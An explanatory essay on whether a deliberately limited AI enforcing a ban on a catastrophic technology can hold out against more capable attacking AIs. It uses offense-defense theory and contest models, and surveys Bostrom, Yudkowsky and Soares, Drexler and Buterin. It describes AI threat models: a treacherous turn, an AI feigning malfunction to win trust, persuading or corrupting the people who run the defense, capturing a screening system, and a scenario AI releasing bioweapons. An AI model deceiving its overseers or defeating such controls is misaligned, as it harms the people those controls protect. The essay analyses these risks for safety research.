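# Whether a Weaker Defending AI Can Hold Out Against Stronger Attacking AIs

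## What the question asks and how attack and defense are compared

People can set up an AI system to prevent one particular thing, give it the powers it needs for that, and otherwise keep it limited. Suppose a group of states bans a catastrophic technology, such as a method for making an unusually lethal pathogen, and puts such a system in charge of enforcing the ban. It screens orders for synthetic DNA and holds administrator accounts on the networks of laboratories that could do the work, and the most advanced computer chips can't be sold without its approval. Its makers keep its abilities modest, partly because the job is narrow and partly because a modest system is easier to supervise. Development continues elsewhere, and some years later other AI systems plan better than it does and find software flaws that it misses. Some of them, or the people who run them, want to end the ban.

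The question is whether a weaker AI system can hold out against more capable ones, and for how long. Here, the defender is the weaker system together with the people and institutions through which it acts, and the attacker is the more capable system or systems trying to get past it. The case is hypothetical. The tools for analyzing it come mostly from the study of war and the economics of conflict, where the parties were states, armies and terrorist groups, so they need some adjusting to apply to AI systems.

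### What "weaker" and "overridden" can mean

A side can be weaker in capability, resources or position. *Capability* is how well a system plans, discovers and acts with a given amount of resources. *Resources* are the computing power, money, machines, energy and people it can use. *Position* is the advantage of already holding something, such as a password, high ground, a legal power to refuse a licence or control of a supply. A chess master who starts without a queen against a beginner is ahead in capability but behind in resources. A clerk whose signature a billionaire needs is ahead in position, but probably not in capability or resources.

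This case assumes that the defender is less capable than the attackers but holds a better position. It leaves open which side has more resources, which matters a great deal. The states behind the ban might run far more computers than the rivals do, or far fewer. Each side's capability, position and resources can also change, since a more capable system can earn money and use it to buy chips or buy out a supplier.

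To *override* the defender is to end its ability to prevent what its makers set it up to prevent. An attacker can do this in several ways. It can defeat the defender outright, by breaking into its servers or shutting down the data centre that houses them. It can *bypass* the defended position, for example by building its own DNA synthesis machine if the defender screens every order that commercial suppliers receive. It can *capture* the position and use it, so that the screening system keeps running but approves the attacker's orders. It can also outlast the defender, waiting until its funding lapses, its hardware ages or the states behind it lose interest. A *chokepoint* is a passage, supplier or control that others need and cannot quickly replace, which makes it the hardest kind of position to bypass and the one most worth capturing.

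### The offense-defense balance

Scholars of international security use the term *offense-defense balance* to compare attack with defense. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) informally defines it as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. Garfinkel and Dafoe credit the foundational article to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who in 1978 distinguished between what a dollar of offensive spending accomplishes against a dollar of defensive spending and what a side gains by moving first. Most later writers kept only the spending question, and Garfinkel and Dafoe follow Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann in treating first-strike advantage as a separate concept.

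In 1995, Sean Lynn-Jones, an editor of the journal *International Security*, defined the balance between attack and defense as a ratio of spending. If a state must spend $3 million on forces to successfully attack a state that has spent $1 million on defense, the balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) preferred the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out a difference between the two definitions. Lynn-Jones's wording implies that if $3 million is just enough to offset $1 million, then $6 million is just enough to offset $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio depends on what the defender has actually deployed, so it can change as the forces grow.

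A border wall illustrates how the balance between attack and defense can depend on how much both sides spend. A defender that can afford to wall only half its border gains little, because the attacker can go around the end, so walling the whole border is far more than twice as useful. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the historical example of the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that did not cover the Belgian frontier, apparently in part because of the cost. Germany's 1940 plan exploited that gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the defense might have done notably better if both sides had had twice the money. They apply the same reasoning to undiscovered flaws in software.

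They also drop the assumption that an attack is certain either to succeed or to fail. One can then ask what ratio of investments would give the attacker a chosen level of expected success, or how much expected success a chosen ratio would give. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, had already applied versions of both measures to wars of conquest. He considered the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of conquering a state, and the probability that a determined aggressor could subjugate a state with comparable resources. He adds that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he uses "offense dominant" to mean only that conquest is easier than usual. That remark is about armies taking territory and isn't evidence that guarding a computer network is easier than breaking into one.

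Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is often better to speak of *an* offense-defense balance than of *the* balance, because a balance exists relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. This matters for the AI system enforcing a ban, since each way of defeating the ban is a different objective. Breaking into the system's servers might be very expensive, while building a synthesis machine in a country that never signed the ban might cost very little. Defense would then have the advantage in protecting the servers but not in upholding the ban.

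Some scholars think the concept of an offense-defense balance cannot be fixed. The political scientist Jack Levy objected in 1984 that it was too vague to be useful, and Lynn-Jones (2001) notes in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* that critics have since made similar objections to newer definitions. Van Evera includes technology, doctrine, geography, domestic politics and diplomacy in the balance. His critics say that a balance this broad cannot be measured, and that his main prediction, that war is more likely when conquest is easy, is nearly true by definition. Critics of Glaser and Kaufmann say that their definition conflates the balance with power and skill.

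Lynn-Jones concedes a fair amount of this. He advises his colleagues to stop looking for a single balance and accept that there are several, with different theories for each. He imagines measuring the purely technological balance at the US Army's training centre in California. Each year, a defending commander would get a fixed sum to spend on weapons and troops, and an attacking commander would get larger and larger sums until the attacker won every time, or 70 or 90 percent of the time. The sum at which that happened would be the balance for that year. He admits that the exercise could not measure the balance in past eras. The idea is more realistic for software, because the owners of an attacking system can run it against a copy of a defended network as often as they like. However, a copy leaves out the officials, suppliers and buildings that make up much of the defender's position.

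The complaint about skill matters most when the contestants are AI systems of unequal capability. Under the technological definition, all states can in principle obtain the same weapons, so the balance is the same for everyone and an attacker's skill is considered separately. Another definition in Lynn-Jones's survey treats military skill and how states use their forces as the main determinants, so the balance exists only between a particular pair. Either definition is defensible, but anyone who says that the balance favors the defender has to specify which one they are using, because the two can lead to opposite conclusions when the gap in capability is large enough.

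### A formula for a single contest

Economists who study conflict use what they call a *contest success function*, a formula that gives an attack's expected success from what each side puts in. Garfinkel and Dafoe write it in general terms as F(A, D), where A measures the attacker's investment and D the defender's. The simplest version that yields a probability is the ratio form:

attacker's chance = A / (A + D)

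The attacker's chance of winning is its share of the two sides' total strength, as in a lottery where each unit of strength is a ticket. Each side's strength is its resources multiplied by its effectiveness per unit, and the defender's is multiplied again by its positional advantage. Suppose the defender has 100 times the attacker's resources and a position that triples their value, while the attacker is 50 times as effective with each unit. The attacker's strength, A, is then 1 × 50 = 50, the defender's, D, is 100 × 3 = 300, and the attacker's chance is 50/(50 + 300), or about 14%. The factor of three echoes a military rule of thumb about attacking prepared lines, but all these numbers are invented. Nobody has measured any of them for a real pair of AI systems, and the example shows only how the quantities trade off against one another.

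The attacker's chance of success depends on how it tries to override the defender. The 14% applies to a frontal attempt to defeat it. If the attacker finds a route where the defender's position gives no advantage, but the defender can still use all its resources, the factor of three drops out and the chance becomes 50/150, or 33%. On a route the defender has not covered at all, D is zero and the attacker succeeds. If the attacker captures the position, the factor of three applies to the attacker instead, so A becomes 150 against a D of 100 and the chance rises to 60%.

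In the same invented contest, the balance can be measured by what the attacker would need for an even chance of success, which is a total of 300. Measured in effective strength, the ratio is 300 to the defender's 100 before position is counted, or 3:1, which comfortably favors defense. Measured in resources, the attacker reaches 300 with 6 units to the defender's 100, a ratio of 0.06:1, which looks like an overwhelming advantage for offense. Both ratios are correct. Garfinkel and Dafoe list resources, capabilities and lost utility as measures of investment and recommend none of them for every purpose. When the two sides differ greatly in capability, the choice of measure determines which side the balance appears to favor. The attacker in this contest has only one unit and a 14% chance of success, which can't be worked out from either ratio alone.

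The ratio form is a modeling choice. A common generalization raises both totals to a power *r*, which sets how decisive an edge in strength is. The attacker's chance of winning is 29% when *r* is one half, 14% when *r* is 1, and less than 3% when *r* is 2. As *r* grows without limit, that chance falls to zero and the stronger side always wins, a case economists call the auction form. No one knows which value would suit a contest between AI systems. For any value of *r*, doubling both totals leaves the result unchanged, so the formula builds in Lynn-Jones's constant ratio and cannot represent the half-finished wall.

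It also covers only one attempt. An attacker with an independent 14% chance on each of ten tries has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Where one gap suffices, and where every input counts

The odds in a single encounter are thus of limited use unless we also know how the encounters combine. Suppose a defender has 100 gaps to guard and holds each with 99% reliability, and a breach at any one is enough to override it. Its chance of holding all 100 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the attacker's chance is 63%. At 99.9% reliability, the attacker's chance drops below 10%. If reliability stays at 99% but the number of gaps grows to 1,000, the defender's chance of survival is about one in 23,000.

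The defender is better off when the attacker must overcome every barrier instead of just one. An attacker that wants to build the banned technology itself might need five inputs, such as chips, specialized equipment, a precursor chemical, skilled staff and a place to test. If it has an independent 50% chance of getting each, its chance of getting all five is about 3%. The defender is much safer than in the previous arrangement, even though each barrier stops the attacker only half the time, whereas each gap there held 99 times in 100. But the defender is no longer safe if the attacker has a 90% chance of getting each input, which gives it a 59% chance of getting all five.

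Game theorists call the side that must succeed everywhere the *weakest-link* player and the side that needs only one success the *best-shot* player. Attackers and defenders can each be in either role. Chowdhury (2016) observes that terrorists attacking a country need only one success, so the intelligence agencies must stop every attack. In other conflicts the roles are reversed. Much of the disagreement about protective AI systems is about which role the defender has. The answer may differ between the defender's servers, where one flaw may be enough for an attacker to succeed, and the supply chain the defender controls.

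So far the reliability of each gap has been a given, but in practice it depends on the resources the defender commits there, and defending more fronts leaves less for each. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) studies this situation. The defender must hold every front, the attacker needs to win only one, and a lottery of the kind just described decides each. If the defender spreads the invented total of 300 from before evenly over ten fronts, and the attacker does the same with its 50, each front pits 30 against 5. The attacker's chance on each front is still 14%, but its chance of winning at least one is 79%.

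Clark and Konrad's players also decide how much effort the contest is worth to them, which makes the result worse for the defender. When there are many fronts, the defender's payoff is zero even if it has an advantage at each of them, and in equilibrium there is some probability that it surrenders without making any effort. A payoff of zero means that defending leaves it no better off on average than giving up, though it may still win sometimes. It is doubtful how far this applies to an AI system, because one whose makers gave it no option of giving up will not surrender to save effort, although the states that fund it might make that calculation on its behalf. The defender's effort would still be spread thinly, since that follows from its budget and the number of fronts, regardless of its goals.

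Under the lottery form, the attacker does better by spreading its effort across the ten fronts, which gives it a 79% chance of success, compared with 63% if it puts all 50 on one front. When the larger force on a front always wins, the attacker does better by concentrating. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) defines a best-shot strategy as putting all of one's effort into a single, randomly selected type of attack. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2010), in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, tested both versions on human players. When the larger force always won, attackers struck a single random target more than 80% of the time, as the theory predicts. Under the lottery form they still did so almost 45% of the time, although the theory recommends spreading out. A defender that plans only for the attack the theory recommends may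 therefore prepare for the wrong one, at least against human attackers.

The defender can be unpredictable too. In a *Colonel Blotto* game, which the mathematician Émile Borel first formulated in 1921, two players simultaneously divide fixed budgets among several contests, and whoever puts more into a contest wins it. Paarporn and Marden (2026) explain in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* that an opponent who can anticipate a fixed plan can exploit it. Good play therefore usually means choosing among allocations at random with the right probabilities. This guarantees a minimum expected result however cleverly the opponent chooses among the available moves, which makes it attractive to the less capable side. The minimum may still be low if the budget is small, and the guarantee does not cover an attacker that bypasses the defense through a contest not included in the game.

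The 63% and 3% figures also assume that the attacker's success at each gap or input is independent of its success at the others. Real defenses share operating systems, suppliers and staff, so they tend to fail together. Suppose that in one case out of ten the attacker has a general method that gives it a 10% chance of opening each of the 100 gaps, and that otherwise it can open none. Each gap still holds 99% of the time on average, but the attacker's chance of getting through at least one falls from 63% to 10%, because its successes are concentrated in the same few cases. Correlation helps the attacker when it needs all five inputs. If half the time it has a method that gives it a 90% chance of getting each input, and the other half its chance is 10%, the average per input is still 50%, but its chance of getting all five rises from 3% to 30%.

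| Attacker's chance of success | Independent | Partly shared cause | All succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of 100 gaps is enough (1% each) | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| All five inputs are necessary (50% each) | 3% | 30% | 50% |

A wide lead in capability is a likely source of this kind of correlation, since a trick that fools one supplier's checks will often fool the next supplier's too. The correlation helps the defender with 100 gaps only if the average reliability of each gap stays the same, and a more capable attacker will probably lower it. The defender that relies on five separate refusals is worse off both because each refusal becomes less likely and because the five are no longer independent.

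## The view that a more capable attacker gets past any fixed position

All of those calculations start from a fixed list of gaps or inputs. Some writers on AI risk expect the more capable side to win because the defender cannot list every gap and the attacker will find one it missed. If they are right, extra effort at the known gaps can at most delay the attacker.

### Decisive strategic advantage

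The best-known term for what such an attacker would have is *decisive strategic advantage*, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading guide to his book, summarizes it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom (2014) writes in *Superintelligence* that any attempt to stop an AI that already has this advantage will fail. That is close to true by definition, since an AI that someone could stop would not have the advantage. The claim leaves open whether a lead in capability is enough to give an AI that advantage.

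Bostrom thinks that if AI progress suddenly accelerates, a project that starts only slightly behind the leader might still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in a reply that Grace published with her summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely. One commenter answered that the team would need only a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere.

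Christiano's objection is much weaker when the target is a single defender. An attacker may only have to get one order past the DNA screening of the system that enforces a ban to defeat it, and it could do that while far too weak to dominate anything else.

Bostrom's own claims also assume a wider capability gap than the one in this case. According to *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading guide, he counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. The attackers here are more capable than a deliberately limited defender, which is a far lower standard. In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, he draws his conclusion about what a superintelligence would do "without knowing anything about the detailed means", but only if the AI has no intellectual peers and humans have not arranged effective safety measures in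 advance. Several rival attackers might be one another's peers, and the defender is itself a safety measure that people arranged in advance, though its effectiveness is in dispute.

### The argument from unforeseen moves

A second argument for the attacker, which does not require world domination, is that defenders cannot foresee everything a more capable AI might do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), titled the sixth chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "We'd Lose". Their online *Resources for Chapter 6* calls trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs "a dicey affair". As Scott Alexander points out in his *Book Review* (2025), the book's detailed takeover story is only an example, given with the caveat that nobody can know for sure how it would happen. Bostrom likewise thinks that an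 advanced AI would weigh many strategic considerations and that it would be "hubristic to suppose that we could anticipate all of them".

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, uses the term "wildcard factor" for the possibility that a superintelligence might act in some decisive way that people cannot predict, because it is by definition far more intelligent than they are. He gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he spoke as an expert in explosives. Leahy did know about explosives, but he had learned about them when they were all chemical.

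For a less capable defender, the argument can run as follows:

1. The defender prepares for attacks that it or its designers can conceive of. (Premise)
2. A more capable attacker can search a larger set of possible attacks. (Premise)
3. Some of the attacks open to it are therefore ones for which the defender has made no specific preparation. (Follows from 1 and 2)
4. At least one of those attacks would also get past the defender's general protections. (Premise)
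5. The attacker has the time, money and information to find that attack and carry it out. (Premise)
6. The attacker chooses when and where to strike, so the defender cannot learn from the attack and adapt first. (Premise)
7. The attacker overrides the defender. (Follows from 3 to 6)

The first three lines are hard to dispute, but they establish only that the defender has overlooked something, not that what it overlooked would work as an attack. A player who has learned how to draw at noughts and crosses will draw against any opponent, however skilled, because there is no winning move to find. Likewise, a locked door stops thieves with tools the locksmith never imagined, provided that none of those tools opens it and there is no other way in.

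The size of the attacker's search matters less than how often an overlooked attack succeeds. Suppose the attacker tries 1,000 attacks that the defender has never considered, each with an independent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 63% if each has a one-in-a-thousand chance, but only 0.1% if each has a one-in-a-million chance. Nobody knows which success rate is closer for a real defended position, and the argument doesn't include an estimate.

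Bostrom's idea of a *treacherous turn* supports the premise about timing. An AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. He also describes an AI that malfunctions in a reassuring way and lets its makers terminate it, so that they trust its successor more. An attacker might work for years as a well-behaved laboratory assistant, placing orders that the defender approves, and its clean record would be poor evidence of what it would do later.

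However, waiting can also hurt the attacker. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, quote the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that a model which knows its makers will replace it in months may have to act as soon as it has any chance. An attacker with close rivals is under similar pressure, and the defender might then face an early, clumsy attempt from which it could learn. Barten and Martin, who used AI assistance for about half of their text, also identify an advantage for the attacker, which can break into servers or spend stolen money, while a defensive AI answers to people who must obey the law. The defender in this case has legal powers of its own, but it might be unable to act against a rival's preparations until the rival breaks a law.

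### Persuading the people who run the defense

Some attacks are easy to foresee but may still be hard to stop. The defender depends on people who maintain its servers, pay for it and can change its rules, and an attacker could try to win them over. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one researcher's personal commentary on a scenario of rapid AI progress, predicts that advanced AIs will use "superpersuasion" to enlist people, especially those in leadership positions. It describes the game as "basically over" once an AI can influence the people who control it.

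The best evidence on how persuasive current AI systems are comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader, without being told which it was, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

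The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The "selected laypeople" had placed at the top of a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters chose the issues and did an average of eight hours of paid research, and the best performers could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
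|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

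The AI's advantage appears to come from writing more text, faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

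Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later. The shift produced by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. An attacker trying to wear down public support for a ban would therefore have to keep talking to people, but the fading would matter much less to one that only needed an official to approve an order that day.

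The experiments did not test anyone like that official. The participants were paid volunteers who discussed policy with a stranger and stood to lose at most £1 by changing their minds. They had no training in resisting manipulation, no warning that the partner might be hostile and no rule requiring them to refuse. Someone who runs a screening system might have all three, as well as a job to lose and a colleague who must also sign. A 13-point shift in agreement doesn't show how likely such a person is to break a rule.

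Some results suggest that knowledge and suspicion might offer limited protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. Neither finding is a good substitute for a test on trained guards who expect an attack, because knowing about an issue such as rail policy is different from knowing that the person in the chat wants your password.

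### Whether cleverness can replace experiments

Critics of the argument from unforeseen moves often dispute its assumption about time and information. Much of what an attacker needs to know can only come from measurement. A brilliant chemist still has to wait for a reaction to finish, and thought alone can't show which of two theories is true if both fit the existing data equally well. Some people who worry about advanced AI accept part of this. Nielsen writes that a superintelligence would still be constrained by physics, chemistry, biology, economics and computational complexity. MIRI's commentary on *AI 2027* predicts slightly slower progress than the scenario does, mainly because of bottlenecks.

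Yudkowsky has replied that people are bad at judging where those limits lie. In a passage quoted in *Contra EY*, he recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without planet-sized computers. He says this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system. This is a fair point against anyone who confidently declares a problem impossible. But AlphaFold learned from public data that laboratories had spent decades collecting, so its success doesn't show that an attacker could manage without experiments on questions nobody has yet investigated.

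The attacker could also do its experiments in secret. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that orders proteins from a commercial firm and persuades someone who doesn't know it is an AI to do the laboratory work. But here the defender screens such orders, so the attacker would first have to find an unscreened supplier or corrupt the screening. The scenario therefore assumes that the attacker can get past the defender, which is what it was supposed to explain.

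The need for experiments protects the defender more against the banned technology itself than against a break-in or a corrupted official. An attacker with a copy of the defender's software can test thousands of intrusions on its own machines, and it can practise persuasion on people who have nothing to do with the ban. But it cannot speed up cell growth in the same way.

*AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even "merely human-level" AI could win by quickly coming to rival human civilization in population and resources. This avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on an unforeseen discovery. But the attacker then wins by having more resources, so a defender that could keep it from acquiring them could hold out against this kind of attack.

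Even if experiments only slow the attacker down, the delay may be valuable. Barten and Martin's post cites arguments from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Commenting on the post and those arguments, Seth Herd calls defenses of this kind a stopgap against truly superhuman AI, worth "months to years of improved safety". He gives no calculation for that range.

### Whether the argument proves too much

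The defender can never refute the claim that the attacker will use a route nobody can name. Even if the defender blocks every known route, a critic can repeat the claim after each improvement. The same reasoning would imply that no bank can keep out a burglar slightly cleverer than the designer of its vault, but many banks do keep such burglars out.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book lacks the evidence needed to support its title. The three run an AI company, so they have a stake in the matter, but reviewers with less at stake have raised a similar doubt. A review in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, lists three questions the book leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of Bostrom's reasoning, includes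 the supporting claim that a superintelligence has the means to take control of any resource on earth, and anyone who starts from that claim has already assumed that the defender loses.

Defenders of the argument can answer that we often know who will win without knowing how. A chess beginner should expect to lose to a grandmaster, even though foreseeing all the grandmaster's moves would take more skill than a beginner has. But that confidence rests on a long record of games between strong and weak players under the same rules. There is no such record of weaker AI systems defending laboratories and chip supplies against stronger ones. A long period without an attack would not settle whether the defender is secure either, because an attacker that was waiting would look the same from outside as one that had no way in.

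They can also point out that the opposite claim is no easier to test. A defender that says no unforeseen attack exists is making a claim about attacks it has not thought of, and it has even less evidence than its critics. This is a good reason to distrust any assurance that a position is safe, but it does not justify near certainty that the position will fall, particularly when the attacker is only modestly more capable and has few possible routes.

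A claim about a particular attack could at least be checked. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes choosing a technology and specifying how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control. The next step is to estimate how long they would need to develop the technology. For a ban on a pathogen, the estimate would give roughly how long the defender had to hold out. According to Epoch AI, almost nobody is working on such estimates.

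## The view that a prepared defender can hold against smarter rivals

The defender's head start matters as well as the length of the attack. The defender may have had years to prepare before any capable rival existed, and it could use them to close routes of attack one by one while nobody was trying to stop it. Some writers think enough such preparation could hold off even a superintelligent attacker.

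### Drexler's case for preparing first

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, gives the fullest version of the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects advanced AI to be a growing collection of services that each do a bounded task, rather than the usual picture of a single agent with its own plans. A translation service, for example, might draw on extensive knowledge of chemistry and history to improve its translations and still only translate. One of the services would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do whatever an agent could. Drexler calls this *comprehensive AI services*.

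His argument about defense has four steps:

1. People will have superintelligent services, or easily could, before anyone builds an independent agent at that level.
2. They can use those services to strengthen their defenses.
3. No comparable opponent exists yet, so the defenses can become very strong.
4. Strong defenses can constrain the agents that appear later, including hostile ones.

Drexler hedges the first step, as he often does, by saying that services "will (or readily could)" come first. The words in brackets mean only that preparation is possible, and a society that had the chance to prepare but didn't use it would be no safer for having had it.

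Preparation would start with a design competition between AI systems, in which a "red team" looks for attacks and a "blue team" looks for ways to block them. Drexler would tilt the simulations to overrate the attackers' abilities, and would give the defenders a huge advantage in quantity. He adds that a thorough search would require knowing, at least on paper, nearly every technology anyone could build. Governments would then deploy the resulting defenses before they needed them. From then on, they would watch untrusted actors closely enough to put a reliable upper limit on the physical threat each could pose, and step in where necessary.

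Drexler answers Bostrom's idea of "superpowers" in the same way. He distinguishes superpowers, which depend on a huge lead over everyone else, from "supercapabilities", which only have to far exceed today's standards. An AI that writes software far better than any present-day company has a supercapability, but it has no superpower if the systems guarding against it write software equally well.

Drexler calls all this an abstract sketch and sets aside the politics, including why powerful states would accept the surveillance.

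### What is left when the defender is less capable

Drexler's defending systems are superintelligent. He gives them "arbitrarily large advantages in resources" and a head start, but never supposes that they are less capable than the agents they hold back. The defender considered here is less capable than its attackers, so only part of his argument applies to it.

The advantage in resources carries over best. In the hypothetical contest described earlier, the defender would need about 17 times the attacker's resources for an even chance of winning, and 1,650 times to cut the attacker's chance to 1%. A coalition of large states might have that much of an advantage over a small group, but hardly over another large state.

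The design competition carries over worst, because a red team that is no more capable than the defender will miss attacks that a better one would find. The argument from unforeseen moves rests on this weakness. Tilting the exercise toward the attacker, as Drexler does, is a partial remedy. The defender can assume that a rival is able to corrupt any one official, without knowing how, and so require approval from three offices that share no staff. It can also assume that an intruder already controls every computer connected to the internet. Planning this way protects against the result of an attack whatever the method, but only if somebody thought of that kind of result, and each pessimistic assumption makes the defense slower and more expensive.

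Surveillance depends partly on the defender's intelligence. Counting machines and metering electricity takes little, but working out what a rival could do with those machines takes much more, because a more capable system gets more from the same laboratory. A defender that underestimates this difference will set its limits too high.

Drexler also notes that crude security measures might need strong interventions or tight limits on everyone's physical resources, whereas well-designed ones could be milder. A less capable defender will probably have the crude kind. It might still hold out by imposing such restrictions, but the states behind it would find them hard to tolerate for decades, and an attacker could wait for those states to give up.

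The defender could get around some of this if more capable systems under its makers' control designed the defenses once and left it to run them, just as a bank guard doesn't need to be able to build a vault. But the design would stay fixed while the rivals kept improving.

### Whether the careful side gets there first

All of this assumes that responsible people have the powerful services before anyone else has something comparable. In *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), Peter McCluskey, an investor and blogger, considers this assumption plausible but "one of the weakest parts" of the analysis. He might be confident that large, cautious institutions would build human-level AI first if it needed expensive hardware. But Drexler's own estimates suggest that existing supercomputers already had roughly the raw computing power of a human brain, so many more groups might be able to try. McCluskey worries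 that a poorly funded startup would be more tempted than Google to gamble on a dangerous agent. He is about 50% confident that AI services, plus ordinary vigilance by developers, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe, and he sees them as a way to postpone the need for a permanent solution.

Another objection is that a secret advance in hardware could destroy the rough equality that deters everyone from attacking. Suppose American engineers discover how to run neural networks far more efficiently, and the government classifies the discovery. Even if American AI software leaked, nobody else would have the machines to run it, and the United States could use the software against others with little fear of retaliation.

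Drexler accepts that such gaps can open, and writes that automating AI research could put the leader far ahead of the second-placed group and give it a decisive advantage. His plan might still cope, because its defenses rely more on a large surplus of resources than on equality, and its surveillance should detect a dangerous build-up. But surveillance is a weak safeguard if the advance is in efficiency, since the new chips might sit in ordinary buildings and draw ordinary amounts of power. It fails altogether if the country with the secret also runs the inspections.

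A defender that is less capable from the outset lacks the equality in Drexler's argument. The argument can still help it only through whatever its makers built while they were ahead.

### Buterin's objection to *AI 2027*

Vitalik Buterin makes a related case against the story of human defeat in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds superhuman AI. In the worse of the scenario's two endings, the leading AI, Consensus-1, releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

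In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario's leading AI gains almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same. Yet the scenario includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can surely install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings. He expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but his objection doesn't depend on that timing.

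**Biology.** Buterin would combine cleaner indoor air, tests that quickly tell people they are infected, and stronger immune defenses. He guesses that these would cut transmission by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5, or 18 in total, and gives a range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. For measles, that is true only near the top of his range. Epidemiologists usually estimate that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. Dividing by 18 brings this to 1 or below, so an outbreak can't grow, but dividing by 10 leaves it at 1.2 to 1.8. He also relies on widespread genetic sequencing to detect an unknown virus before it spreads everywhere.

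Buterin concedes that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. He hopes that a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and has a lot to lose. This is less reassuring for a defender facing several rivals, because the one with the least to lose might attack anyway.

**Computer security.** He thinks defenders will eventually have the advantage in software. If only the attacker has a superintelligent tool for finding bugs, the attacker will find many, but once such tools are widely available, developers can run them before release and fix what they find. Some bugs will survive because human intentions are hard to specify and because companies won't bother to perfect unimportant programs, but he thinks neither reason applies to the systems that keep people alive. His evidence includes a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines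 of code, which he took from a survey by an AI research tool, and he admits to being more optimistic than most experts. His better argument is that if a hundred million superintelligent copies can't write secure code, then superintelligence is much less powerful than the scenario supposes, though this helps the defender only if the copies are working for it.

To protect people from AI persuasion, Buterin wants them to have AI systems on their own devices that are loyal to them and warn them of manipulation. He thinks anyone facing a superintelligent persuader should have a "slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer" on their side. Equipping the whole public would be slow, so he would settle for equipping politicians, civil servants and key programmers. A defending AI could give the same protection to the few officials who can change its rules.

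The analyzer is the essay's closest example of a weaker AI holding off a stronger one, and it matters a great deal that the analyzer is only slightly weaker. Buterin says defense is unrealistic if one actor gets so far ahead that nobody else comes close to keeping up. His argument also requires that Consensus-1 doesn't control all local security forces, can't hack everyone's defenses at once and doesn't dominate the flow of information.

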